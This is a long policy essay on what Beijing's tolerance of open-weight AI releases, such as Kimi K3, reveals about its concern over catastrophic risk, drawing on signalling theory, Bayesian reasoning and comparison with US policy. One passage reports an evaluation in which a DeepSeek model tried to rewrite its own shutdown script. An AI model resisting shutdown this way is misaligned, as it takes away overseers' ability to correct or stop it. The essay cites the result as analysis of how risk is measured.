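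Zhang Huibin, one of the two legal scholars who wrote about the gap in American law, describes open models as a digital public good and argues that countries that adopt them will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" (以技术带规则) and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules on their own.

The technical half of that prediction is plausible. Developers who start from Qwen get used to its file formats and tools, and Luong warns that Chinese base models could shape AI systems far beyond China's borders. The claim about governance norms is much weaker. Singapore gained broad language coverage by building on Qwen, but using the model does not oblige it to regulate AI as China does, and Beijing cannot threaten to withdraw a file that Singapore has already downloaded. Open weights appeal to foreign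 governments partly because they give China so little control over the user, which also limits what China can demand in return.

Chatham House, a London research institute, reads WAICO as an attempt to counterbalance the United States in setting norms for AI. Its paper *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) adds that Beijing, like Washington, talks mostly about who may have AI models and little about what the models can do. A government mainly interested in influence would talk this way, but so might one that was privately worried, because it would be unlikely to advertise the dangers of a product it was offering to 28 other countries.

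### What large gains imply about concern

If these benefits are as large as Cheung and Wang believe, then by Webster's reasoning a moderately worried government would allow open release just as an unworried one would, and outsiders couldn't tell which it was from the permission alone. The strategic reading therefore weakens the argument that Beijing is indifferent, but doesn't show that Beijing is concerned. Cheung and Wang write that Beijing has not ignored the risks, and that security concerns have not yet changed its decision.

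Even officials who allow open release for its economic and diplomatic benefits must think that a disaster is unlikely or some way off, because nobody would accept a likely mass-casualty attack in exchange for more downloads. The argument also depends on how much China gains from the particular models that cause concern. Most of the more than two million public models that Hugging Face counted in its spring review are far too weak to help anyone build a weapon, and a worried government could still allow them.

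### Whether the strongest models need to be open

Much of the strategy would still work if Chinese companies published only older or smaller models. Lambert and Brand attribute about 75% of downloads to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas K3 has 2.8 trillion. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including Moonshot and Z.ai. Alibaba built this lead while keeping its flagship, Qwen 3 Max, closed and selling access to it. Developers could give chipmakers and ministries the newest weights under private agreements, and a factory inspecting display panels does not need a frontier model.

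DeepSeek's short-lived policy of December 2026 drew a similar distinction. According to 观察者网, models that tested below the best existing open ones needed only routine evaluation before release, while those that matched the world's best in a dangerous field needed a documented safety margin. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights in the same document, so it evidently thought it could hold back some models and still benefit from openness.

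The download figures, however, understate what the large models contribute. Automated testing inflates the numbers for small models, and Hugging Face finds that popular small models have only about four times as many downloads as popular models above 100 billion parameters. On OpenRouter, where the figures measure actual use, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 alone handled up to 75.6% of open-model traffic in June 2025. Lambert and Brand think that users of open models choose the best one by default, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. Interest in a model also fades after about six weeks on average.

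American companies could take the place of a Chinese developer that held back. Six months after release, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model was still at about twenty times the top-ten threshold for its size class. BOFIT cites an estimate that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about seven months. If Beijing delayed open-weight releases by six months, the newest downloadable Chinese model would trail them by more than a year.

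With a delay, China would thus lose some prestige, some of the hosting market and some of its pressure on the prices of the best American products. It would keep most of the small-model downloads, the domestic uses and probably projects like Singapore's. The strategic reading explains well why Beijing permits open weights in general, but it is less convincing about K3, whose weights Moonshot published a day ahead of schedule. If the government was worried about that model, it could have delayed the release while losing fairly little. That it didn't is some evidence that it wasn't very worried, or that it valued being near the front more than the adoption figures would justify.

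### Plan or afterthought

Beijing promoted open-source software long before China had a significant AI industry. In the early 2000s, the government funded Red Flag Linux as a replacement for Microsoft Windows. Its 2017 AI plan and 2021 five-year plan both encouraged open-source platforms, and by 2023 China had more open AI models than closed ones. Luong treats this history as the groundwork for the current policy.

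But the general preference for open source did not determine what companies would do with their best models. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024, then more than 100 models and other repositories in 2025, after R1's success. R1 also led Z.ai to change course, for commercial reasons that one of its directors has described openly. Luong says the government's campaign to present China as the world's provider of open AI began in the same period. Premier Li Qiang told an international audience in the summer of 2025 that Chinese innovation was "open and open-source", and a State Council plan that August made open-source AI a priority. Zhang's theory about carrying rules appeared almost a year later. Shao and Graylin insist that the turn to openness was "not the result of some grand strategy" and that private companies were adapting to a shortage of hardware.

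They are probably right about how Beijing's tolerance began, though Cheung and Wang may still be right that it became a strategy. Their evidence for a calculated strategy comes largely from state documents, legal scholars and company founders, and much of it dates from after R1. It suggests that officials found good reasons to support an unexpected success. If so, the strategic gains cannot explain why Beijing allowed R1 in January 2025, when hardly anyone foresaw them, but they may well explain why it allowed V4 and K3.

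A policy that began this way depends on China being behind. As long as American models are better, Chinese companies give away little that their American rivals lack, and they gain users and help from outside developers. If they took the lead, or obtained enough chips to run their models for users worldwide, they would have more to lose by publishing their weights. Beijing might then restrict open weights to protect an advantage, even if its view of catastrophic risk had not changed.

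## The case that open release fits a measured view of risk

A government can fear an AI catastrophe and still permit the releases made so far, if it thinks these models add too little danger to justify giving up the benefits of openness. Webster made the fullest case for this reading in August 2026. He went through the dangers that might lead Beijing to stop a release and suggested why each had not yet led it to do so. He calls these explanations hypotheses, based on a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts. They show how a worried official could have allowed Kimi K3, but not that any official reasoned this way.

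### The threshold rule

Webster thinks officials will step in only when unmitigated risks outweigh the benefits. Although he doesn't write it as a formula, this amounts to a threshold rule in which officials permit a release while p × H < B. After any mitigation, p is the probability that the release leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. H is the harm such a catastrophe would do, and B is what China would lose by withholding the model.

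Officials can be seriously concerned about catastrophe and still permit a release. Suppose, for illustration, that one group of officials values B at 1 and H at 1,000. They should permit the release while p is below one in 1,000. A second group that thinks a catastrophe would be ten times worse should set the limit at one in 10,000. If both groups estimate p for K3 at one in 100,000, both will let Moonshot publish it, although the second group is far more worried.

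B is the loss from withholding one model, which is much smaller than the total value of openness. Most adoption of Chinese models involves small ones, so Beijing could have held back K3 and kept most of the gains. The measured-risk reading therefore holds only if officials judged K3's added risk to be very low, not just smaller than the benefits of China's entire open-source industry.

### Dissent and Party rule

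Webster considers it unlikely that dissidents will trigger a clampdown from Beijing by using open models to get around state controls and organise a revolt, though outsiders often predict this. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to pass several layers of identity checks and use platforms that the state watches. A language model doesn't remove those checks, so the authorities could probably trace any attempt to mobilise people at scale. Developers also train some political discipline into the weights, and a dissident would need expensive hardware to run one of the strongest models privately. Webster adds that the Party would be in danger with or without AI if discontent were widespread enough to overwhelm the security services.

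This weakens the argument based on Beijing's record of censorship. If domestic controls already contain the political danger, officials can regulate chatbots strictly and still permit open-weight releases without being careless about either.

The argument applies better to people inside China than to attackers abroad. In ChinaTalk's July podcast, Jordan Schneider recalled that the New York Times's 2012 reporting on money and elite Chinese politicians changed how officials thought about the public's access to foreign news. Someone abroad with a capable open model might steal and publish more damaging material. But the precedent also supports Webster, since officials concentrated on what people in China could read, and they could do so again.

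### Cyberattacks

Webster thinks cyber risk could eventually lead Beijing to restrict open releases. So far, he argues, a better open model has changed China's position less than it might seem, because China was already very vulnerable to foreign sabotage and espionage. The United States has stronger models and gains little from a Chinese one. The added risk comes from criminals and smaller states, which would also need skill and hardware. Before Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, for example, a team of security experts had been using it to look for flaws, with Anthropic's computing resources. Webster is unsure whether any group has the skill, hardware and motive to attack China and lacks only a better open model.

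A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang more bluntly that publishing the weights changes little, because most people can't run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and the one actor that can, the United States, already has better models. The engineer works for a company that publishes weights, and the claim is too strong, because a criminal organisation or a small state could find the few million dollars that the hardware costs.

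DeepSeek reasoned similarly in its December policy. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company holds that systemic risk depends on a model's capabilities and also on its behavioural tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which people deploy it. That is true, but a developer that publishes weights gives up control of the last three, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the tendencies and choose the resources and setting.

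The need for skill will not protect China indefinitely either. Shen (2026), reporting for the South China Morning Post, describes Mythos as able to find and exploit flaws autonomously. Attackers need less expertise when a model does more of the work, so p could rise quickly even if the number of skilled attackers stayed the same.

### Biological weapons

Webster writes that proof that AI can help make a dangerous pathogen might get Chinese leaders' attention and lead to new controls. A ban on open weights would be only one option. Developers can also keep key information out of the training data and train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and China's rules for generative AI already apply to stages from training data to the finished service. Sheehan and Singer found that China's AI safety framework advises developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons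 from training data.

For an open model, filtering the training data is more useful than training refusals, because fine-tuning can easily remove refusals, while a user has to find missing knowledge before restoring it. But the framework also warns that terrorists could acquire such knowledge through systems that look up outside documents, which filtering would not prevent. Webster says officials may decide these measures are "enough for China", but he does not judge whether they are sufficient.

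### The fast follower

Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces an extraordinary danger, such as loss of control, the Americans will probably encounter it first, because their models are some months ahead. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release, or it could study the American response and allow the release with a specific safeguard. Officials therefore don't have to predict a danger, as long as they notice it in time.

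"In time" means that the danger must become visible, and Beijing must act, before a Chinese company publishes a model of similar ability. Mythos gives a rough idea of how long Beijing might have. Anthropic announced it in April 2026. In July, The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cited estimates that a Chinese laboratory could be as little as four months from an equivalent. ChinaTalk reported two later forecasts. A Z.ai co-founder expected an equivalent before the end of the year, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expected one in February 2027. These forecasts imply a gap of seven to ten months. The Commerce Ministry drafted its export controls in October, six months after the announcement. If Mythos prompted the draft, Beijing reacted one to four months before a Chinese equivalent was expected, but the draft is not yet binding.

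China may also be catching up. On the Brookings podcast, Chan said that many people had expected China to need months, if not more than a year, to match Mythos, but that after K3 this "might be around the corner". If China does catch up, it will have to find the dangers itself instead of learning about them from those ahead.

### What the rule predicts as models improve

If officials follow the threshold rule, we should expect them to restrict the strongest models in the most dangerous fields first and leave small, weak models alone. They should try filtered data, testing and staged release before a ban. As the gap with the United States narrows, they should spend more on their own tests, and they should tighten quickly after a serious American incident. They would also want the legal power to stop a release before they needed to use it. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open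 AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the October draft this way, as a sign that Beijing can stop releases but isn't doing so now.

The strategic reading and the threshold rule predict different restrictions when a model's danger doesn't match its value. The threshold rule would restrict a small model for designing pathogens even if it had few customers, while a government that cared only about industry and influence would have little reason to. Such a government would have more reason to restrict a model that greatly improved Chinese chipmaking but was useless to attackers, which the threshold rule would leave open. The October draft doesn't show which reading is right. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 technologies, including computing clusters, and exempts foreign access through apps and APIs. Keeping a model on its developer's servers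 makes misuse easier to stop and also protects trade secrets.

People who broadly share the measured-risk reading disagree about how dangerous a model must be before China restricts it. Mark Witzke, a scholar of technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that as open models approach Mythos's level of cyber and biological risk, China may make "the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release. A ChinaTalk episode with Matt Sheehan and the technology writer Kevin Xu included the prediction that China would restrict a model of that class and give ministries and central state-owned companies access first. Yet Sheehan also argues, according to The Strategist, that open source has too many political advantages for the Party to drop it. The two views are compatible if Beijing holds back only the most dangerous models.

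Huang Li, a Chinese scholar with state research funding, has proposed a stricter rule, which Cheung and Wang describe. The government would forbid the release of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or could be used to find flaws in computer systems. The rule makes no allowance for a model's benefits. Read literally, it would have barred the release of GLM-5.3, which is good at finding security holes.

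The threshold may also exist for some dangers and not others. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the Shanghai conference, judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support in China, while cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse might have a better chance. If so, officials may have a measured view of misuse but hardly any view of loss of control.

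The Carnegie scholars do not attribute the experts' worries to the leadership. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the specialists behind China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes seem genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but thought the government backs the body mainly because it wants a part in global discussions. Sheehan and Singer wrote that Beijing gives development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. That is compatible with a threshold, though a high one.

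### Warnings that come too late

Published weights stay in circulation, so p has to cover everything people may do with a model in later years. In 2027, someone may find a way to make K3 much more dangerous through further training or better tools, and Beijing could not withdraw the model. Chinese experts know about this problem. Cheung and Wang report that Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised it in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by a division of China's Supreme People's Court. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generation model. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate.

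A follower may also learn less from the leader than the argument assumes. American companies keep their strongest models behind filters and can close an abuser's account. Six months without a disaster from a hosted model is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could run it without those safeguards. A Chinese company that publishes the weights of a similarly capable model is therefore doing something the Americans have not tried.

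The best reply is that a warning can come without a disaster. Anthropic learned what Mythos could do by testing it before criminals had it, and foreign governments learned of the danger from the announcement. Old weights also become less useful to attackers as defenders repair the flaws that those models can find. Such repairs are much less help with biology, because people cannot develop and distribute a vaccine as fast as a company can patch software. For biological risk, a careful follower would have to stop releasing weights well before its models became dangerous, so it would need to know roughly how close they are to that point.

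### Measuring the danger

Officials who underestimate p by a factor of ten may permit a release that their own rule forbids. The Wire China warned in July that some judgments may be wrong without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and that an open model permitted under a poorly set threshold spreads worldwide. Singer and colleagues found that China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes did not itself test frontier models. Some of its member organisations did, including for whether models could advise users on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these tests was sometimes unclear.

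The results depend heavily on how the testers set up the model. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a November 2026 evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. An official who saw only the lower figure would have underestimated how often the version people can download does this.

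An overall lag of six months can be similarly misleading, because a model that trails on average may still lead in one field of risk. For this reason, DeepSeek's policy is to rate models separately in each field.

A defender can answer that the rule doesn't require precise numbers, because officials only need to tell a model far below the danger level from one near it. Comparisons with existing models may be enough for that. DeepSeek planned to work this way. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that the company planned to record the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty, and the marginal and cumulative contribution of a release. But DeepSeek relied on expert judgement and set no fixed numerical limits, and the same report describes the size of the safety margin as a problem the whole industry has yet to solve.

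All of this also concerns one company's method. The state may rely on its contacts with developers. A speaker on ChinaTalk said that a Chinese lab would be engaging in "very bold and self-destructive behavior" if it released a frontier model without giving officials a heads-up. But officials learn from a heads-up only that a model is coming, not how dangerous it is.

### A threshold nobody has stated

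Beijing has published no figure or test for what risk it would consider unacceptable, so the measured-risk reading is open to the objection that nothing could refute it. Whether Beijing permits a model or stops it, a defender of the reading can say the decision shows which side of the threshold the risk was on. Outsiders cannot observe p, H or B, so they can always choose values that fit the decision.

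The charge that the measured-risk reading can't be proved wrong is largely right for the releases already made. The reading explains why Beijing allowed V4 and K3, but rival readings explain it too. The rivals have the same fault, since a person convinced that Beijing is indifferent to catastrophic risk can dismiss any new restriction as protection for Chinese industry. Supporters of the measured-risk reading still have to say in advance what would prove them wrong.

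A Chinese equivalent of Mythos would test the measured-risk reading. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways Beijing might handle such a model. It could let the developer release the model with minimal intervention, give access first to ministries and then to trusted companies, or keep the model secret inside laboratories and government. The measured-risk reading predicts staged access, secrecy, or an open release that follows serious testing and safeguards. If a company published the model's weights and officials had neither tested it nor asked anyone else to, that would be strong evidence against the reading. If the Z.ai co-founder's forecast is right, the test will come before the end of 2026.

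Webster has a more basic doubt about whether to expect a clampdown at all. The expectation may come from a feeling that Chinese leaders are becoming cautious AI safety thinkers, and he admits that he is "far from immune" to such ideas. His comparison with the scholars who kept waiting for China to democratise makes this point. The doubt also applies to his own threshold, because Beijing might respond to every AI-assisted crime by punishing the user and repairing the damage, and never consider a ban on weights.

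But Chinese officials have themselves considered a clampdown. The Wire China reports that the options discussed at the Commerce Ministry's meetings with AI companies went as far as barring public release, and Huang's proposal would make such bans routine in some fields. What officials feared is less certain. Cheung and Wang report that at the same meetings officials suggested treating the leakage or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, which sounds more like a worry about losing secrets than about mass casualties.

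## How much a government's permission can reveal about its fears

All three readings can explain why Beijing let Moonshot publish Kimi K3, but the permission may be more likely under one than another. Scholars of international relations have long studied the similar problem of how a government can judge a rival's intentions when the rival has reasons to mislead it. Most of their work concerns threats of war, but much of it also applies to permission to release AI models.

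### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and no one can verify it. Xi Jinping's statement in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control comes close to cheap talk. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) gives the usual reason for discounting such statements, which is that actors with good intentions and actors with bad ones can both take an action that requires no sacrifice.

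*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can convince others that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking, or sink costs by spending upfront, for instance on mobilising troops. Both work because a leader who was only pretending would usually be unwilling to risk the punishment or bear the expense. Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model, though he noted that the same logic does not seem to hold in every real case.

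*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more kinds of cost. The sender bears installment costs in the future whatever the other side does, as with the upkeep of a military base abroad. It bears reducible costs immediately but can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, low reducible costs made a message more credible, but the other three kinds of cost had to be high to do so.

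*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. A government can tie its hands by publicly pledging to test models, or incur sunk costs by setting up test facilities and a registration scheme for algorithms. Ongoing verification of AI systems imposes installment costs. Investment in more interpretable models is a reducible cost, because the investor may recoup the money later.

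China's registration scheme requires real effort from companies and officials, so it is good evidence that Beijing cares about what AI models do. But the scheme mainly targets political content, so it is weak evidence about whether officials worry about pathogens.

Beijing gave up nothing by permitting K3's release, so the permission reveals little about its fears. Stopping the release would have required some sacrifice, and outsiders would have had trouble explaining it unless officials feared the model or wanted to keep it for China. Xi and Premier Li Qiang have also praised open source in front of foreign audiences, which commits them a little to openness. A later restriction would embarrass them, so it would reveal more than the same restriction from a government that had made no such commitment.

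### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a different distinction, between signals and indices, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote his definitions in a roundtable on his work that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning the parties have agreed on, openly or tacitly. An index carries "some inherent evidence" because observers believe it is inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions. Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, matches signals to what scholars now call cheap talk and indices to costly signals, and describes indices as too costly to fake or too much a part of the actor's make-up to be faked.

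Indices often reveal information that a government would rather keep private, but Jervis's definition does not require this. A government may know others are watching and still be unable to hide what its behaviour shows. It may also try to manipulate an index once it knows others rely on it.

Governments have no shared understanding that letting a company publish weights means "we are not worried", so Beijing's tolerance is not a signal in Jervis's sense. It could be an index, but only if fear of catastrophe reliably leads governments to stop releases. In a parallel Yarhi-Milo gives from the study of war, some analysts believe that leaders start wars to distract their citizens from trouble at home, and they treat unrest in a rival state as a warning of aggression, while analysts who reject that theory learn nothing about the rival's intentions from the same unrest. Likewise, someone who believes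 that worried governments ban open weights will take K3's release as a sign of indifference. Webster does not believe this, so he can infer very little from the release.

An observer's existing opinion of the other country also affects what they treat as evidence. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how British leaders judged Nazi Germany and American leaders judged the Soviet Union. The leaders often disregarded costly actions and relied on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings. She expects hawks to dismiss even a costly reassuring act as a trick, or as something the rival did for its own economic reasons. A later survey experiment supported the theory more. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both of Fearon's signals changed how members of Israel's parliament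 judged another leader's resolve. However, leaders in office have to pick out a signal from many others, whereas an experiment presents one clearly.

Snyder summarises two further errors that Jervis identified. People overestimate how much their opponents intend the harm they cause, and underestimate how much those opponents are reacting to them. The second error is easy to make about open weights. US chip controls helped push Chinese companies towards publishing their models, and an American who forgets this may mistake a reaction to US policy for a sign of recklessness in Beijing.

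### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far an observation should change someone's mind. Here the observation is that the government permitted a release, and the two hypotheses are that the government is unconcerned about catastrophic risk and that it is concerned. The likelihood ratio is the probability of permission from an unconcerned government divided by the probability of permission from a concerned one. The rule is:

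odds of indifference afterwards = odds of indifference beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be concerned or unconcerned about catastrophic risk. An unconcerned government would permit the release with probability 0.95, since it might still stop a model for an unrelated reason. A concerned government would permit it with probability 0.85, because it judges this model not dangerous enough to block. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, so seeing the release permitted raises the observer's belief that the government is unconcerned only from 50% to 53%.

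If a concerned government would instead permit the release with probability 0.20, the ratio becomes 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, and belief in indifference rises to 83%. The only difference between the two cases is how likely the observer thinks a concerned government would be to permit the release.

The starting point matters as well:

| Belief in indifference beforehand | Afterwards, if a concerned government would probably permit (ratio 1.12) | Afterwards, if it would probably refuse (ratio 4.75) |
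|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 83% |
| 80% | 82% | 95% |

With the lower ratio, a person who trusted Beijing and a person who distrusted it will disagree almost as much after K3's release as they did before. Neither has reasoned badly, and arguing more about the release will not bring them together. They would do better to argue about whether the probability in the denominator is 0.85 or 0.20.

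A ban would have been stronger evidence about the government's concern than permission is. On the first set of numbers, a concerned government would stop the release with probability 0.15 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.05. That ratio of three to one would move an observer from even odds to 75% confidence that the government is concerned. On the second set, the ratio is 16 to one and the observer's confidence would rise to 94%. Both results depend on an unconcerned government rarely banning anything. If it often held models back to protect trade secrets, a ban would be much weaker evidence of concern.

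Chinese companies have published many strong models, but each permission counts as separate evidence of indifference only if the decisions were independent, given the government's level of concern. Six independent permissions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, would raise belief in indifference from 50% to 66%. If officials decided once that open release was acceptable and then left the companies alone, the six releases reflect one decision and belief should rise only to about 53%. A later release adds evidence if the model is noticeably more dangerous, because a concerned government would have had a new reason to stop it.

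The example also treats concern as something a government either has or lacks. An official who fears catastrophe but expects it only years from now is about as likely to permit open-weight releases as one who never thinks about it, so we can learn little from permission about which kind of official granted it.

### What decides the ratio

Whether to put the probability that a concerned government would permit K3's release at 0.85 or 0.20 depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks the model looked to officials. Suppose that such a government permits 95% of the models it considers safe enough and 10% of those it considers too dangerous. With the same level of concern about catastrophe, its overall probability of permission is 0.85 if there is about an 88% chance that it considers K3 safe enough, and 0.20 if that chance is only about 12%.

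The calculation depends on what Chinese officials believed about K3 in July 2026, which may have been wrong. Observers can easily use their own opinion of the model instead. Someone who thinks K3 could help a terrorist build a weapon will assume that any concerned government would have stopped its release, and will use the lower figure. If the officials underestimated the danger, their permission is evidence of poor testing more than of indifference, although poor testing may itself come from not caring enough.

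The benefits of release also affect how much permission reveals. If a country would lose a lot by withholding a model, some concerned governments will accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. Suppose this raises the chance that a concerned government permits release from 0.20 to 0.60. The ratio then drops from 4.75 to about 1.6, and the probability that the government is indifferent ends at 61% instead of 83%. Permission is therefore most revealing when a model is plainly dangerous and the country gains little by publishing it.

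Finally, the calculation assumes that the government made a decision about each release. CSET warns that the interests of private AI companies may differ from those of the states where they are based. If officials consider only half of all releases and the rest go ahead without review, a concerned government that would refuse 80% of the models it considered would permit 60% of all models, and an unconcerned one would permit 97.5%. The ratio then falls from 4.75 to about 1.6, and the estimated probability that the government is unconcerned reaches only 62%.

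A government concerned about catastrophic risk would make sure it examined releases. Suppose a concerned government considers 90% of releases and an unconcerned one considers 10%. Permission is then about 3.6 times as likely from the unconcerned government, and the probability that the government is indifferent rises to 78%. So the fact that a company made the decision weakens the evidence of indifference only if officials had no good way to examine the model, or had some reason to think they didn't need to.

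Whether a government tests models carefully is much stronger evidence about its concern over catastrophic risk than whether it permits their release. Concerned and unconcerned governments both have reasons to permit a release, but an unconcerned one has much less reason to fund careful tests.

### Washington permits open weights too

The United States is a useful comparison because it also tolerates open weights, and its government took public action in 2026 that suggests real worry about frontier AI. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss soon afterwards. President Trump had already rescinded his predecessor's order on safety standards and reporting for advanced AI. Özcan and colleagues, also writing in July 2025, found no enforceable American rules aimed specifically at developing or deploying open-weight models.

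Less than a year later, the administration was much more cautious about the strongest closed models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The restriction was brief, but it went further than anything Beijing had publicly done to a Chinese model by then.

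The administration nevertheless left American open-weight models alone. On 4 August it showed leading AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. China's state news agency Xinhua, citing American press reports, said the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Companies could choose whether to submit these models, although some industry representatives thought it risky to skip the review. Open-weight models might have to undergo it later if their capabilities increased sharply.

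Two later documents did little to change this position. A White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security left out open-weight AI, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). The omission is hard to interpret, since a government might list a technology to promote it or to guard it. In late September the administration announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

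Washington restricted models that Anthropic could switch off, but in August it exempted open-weight models, which no one can switch off after release. The Japanese trade site Cloud Watch called this a strange place to draw the line. Anyone who infers from China's tolerance of open releases that it is indifferent to catastrophic risk should find the exemption alarming, because that argument assumes a worried government would act on open release first.

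Observers have not generally concluded that Washington is indifferent. Xinhua had an obvious opportunity to accuse the Americans of carelessness when it reported the exemption, but did not. Dean Ball cites the Trump administration as a government that grew cautious, and the example holds for closed models. But his argument about Beijing requires that a government that understands the danger will also restrict open models, and the example does not show this.

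The most likely explanation for the exemption is that officials thought the open models were not yet dangerous enough to restrict, which is also how the measured-risk reading explains China's tolerance. The provision for a jump in capabilities supports this. Competition probably mattered as well. David Sacks warned after K3's release that America would lose the AI race if it "bogged" itself down with rules that other countries would not follow, but he still wanted to address risks "in a targeted way". Officials in Beijing could likewise be concerned about both competition and risk.

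The American case is therefore some reason to think the probability that a concerned government permits open weights is well above 0.20. But it is only one case, and the models the two countries permitted were not equally powerful. America's strongest models were closed, and the best downloadable ones were mostly Chinese. The US government has not yet had to decide whether an American company may release an open-weight model as strong, relative to the frontier, as K3 was in July.

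The June directive is also imperfect evidence that officials were concerned about catastrophe. It required a licence for foreigners, although an American criminal could misuse Mythos 5 just as badly. Officials may have wanted to keep a powerful tool away from rival states, which is a narrower aim than preventing mass harm. The export controls that China drafted in October are imperfect evidence for the same reason.

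Conclusions about either government may also go out of date quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes a "type shift" problem, in which a state's intentions can change because its officials are replaced or change their minds. American policy moved from the Action Plan to the Anthropic directive in eleven months. The paper also describes a "power shift" problem, in which a state's conduct under today's constraints may be a poor guide to its conduct once it has much more power. China's record of permission dates from a time when its models trailed America's, so it may be a poor guide to what China would permit with much more power.

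### State power over companies

Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington does, which is the best reason for treating the two cases differently. Cheung and Wang found that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. Even for Anthropic's hosted models, lawyers were soon asking whether access by a foreigner counts as an export.

A release that a government could not have stopped is no evidence about that government's fears. If Washington could enforce only half the bans it wanted, the calculation would be the same as for a government that considered only half of all releases. On these numbers, permission would raise the probability that Washington is indifferent from 50% to at most 62%. Beijing can enforce its bans, so its tolerance should be stronger evidence of indifference than Washington's.

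The difference is smaller than it appears. The Commerce Department needed only a letter to make Anthropic shut down two models worldwide, and the industry's unease about skipping a voluntary review suggests that American companies also respond to informal pressure. Foreign observers may also overestimate a government's role in what its companies do. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

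Americans can make the same mistake about Moonshot. Because Beijing has the power to stop K3, its permission reveals more than comparable American permission would. How much more depends on whether anyone in government seriously considered blocking the release before Moonshot published the weights.

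## Whether the state or the companies decide on open release

If nobody in government seriously considered stopping K3, its release is weak evidence of what officials believed. Before mid-2026, companies seem to have made most decisions about open release themselves. They chose differently from one another, and Alibaba reversed its own choice, while Beijing's public praise for open source stayed much the same.

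### Companies that opened and closed their models

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, its director of product and generative AI strategy, later told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's R1 had changed the leadership's thinking (quoted in Cheung and Wang). The company saw that it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API and partnerships. Li also said that a Chinese company can enter the American market only if it is open, because "people just don't accept your API". An American customer that runs Z.ai's weights on its own servers sends no data to China. Li had little reason to tell a foreign newsletter about any official instructions, so the interview doesn't rule them out, but the commercial reasons are enough to explain the change.

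ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. If officials regarded open release as a national strategy, they had good reason to press such a large developer to take part. Either they didn't press the company, or it refused and suffered no visible penalty.

Alibaba has published the weights of most Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max closed. The Chinese outlet The Paper, which Cheung and Wang cite, described a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and management, which was more concerned with API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud.

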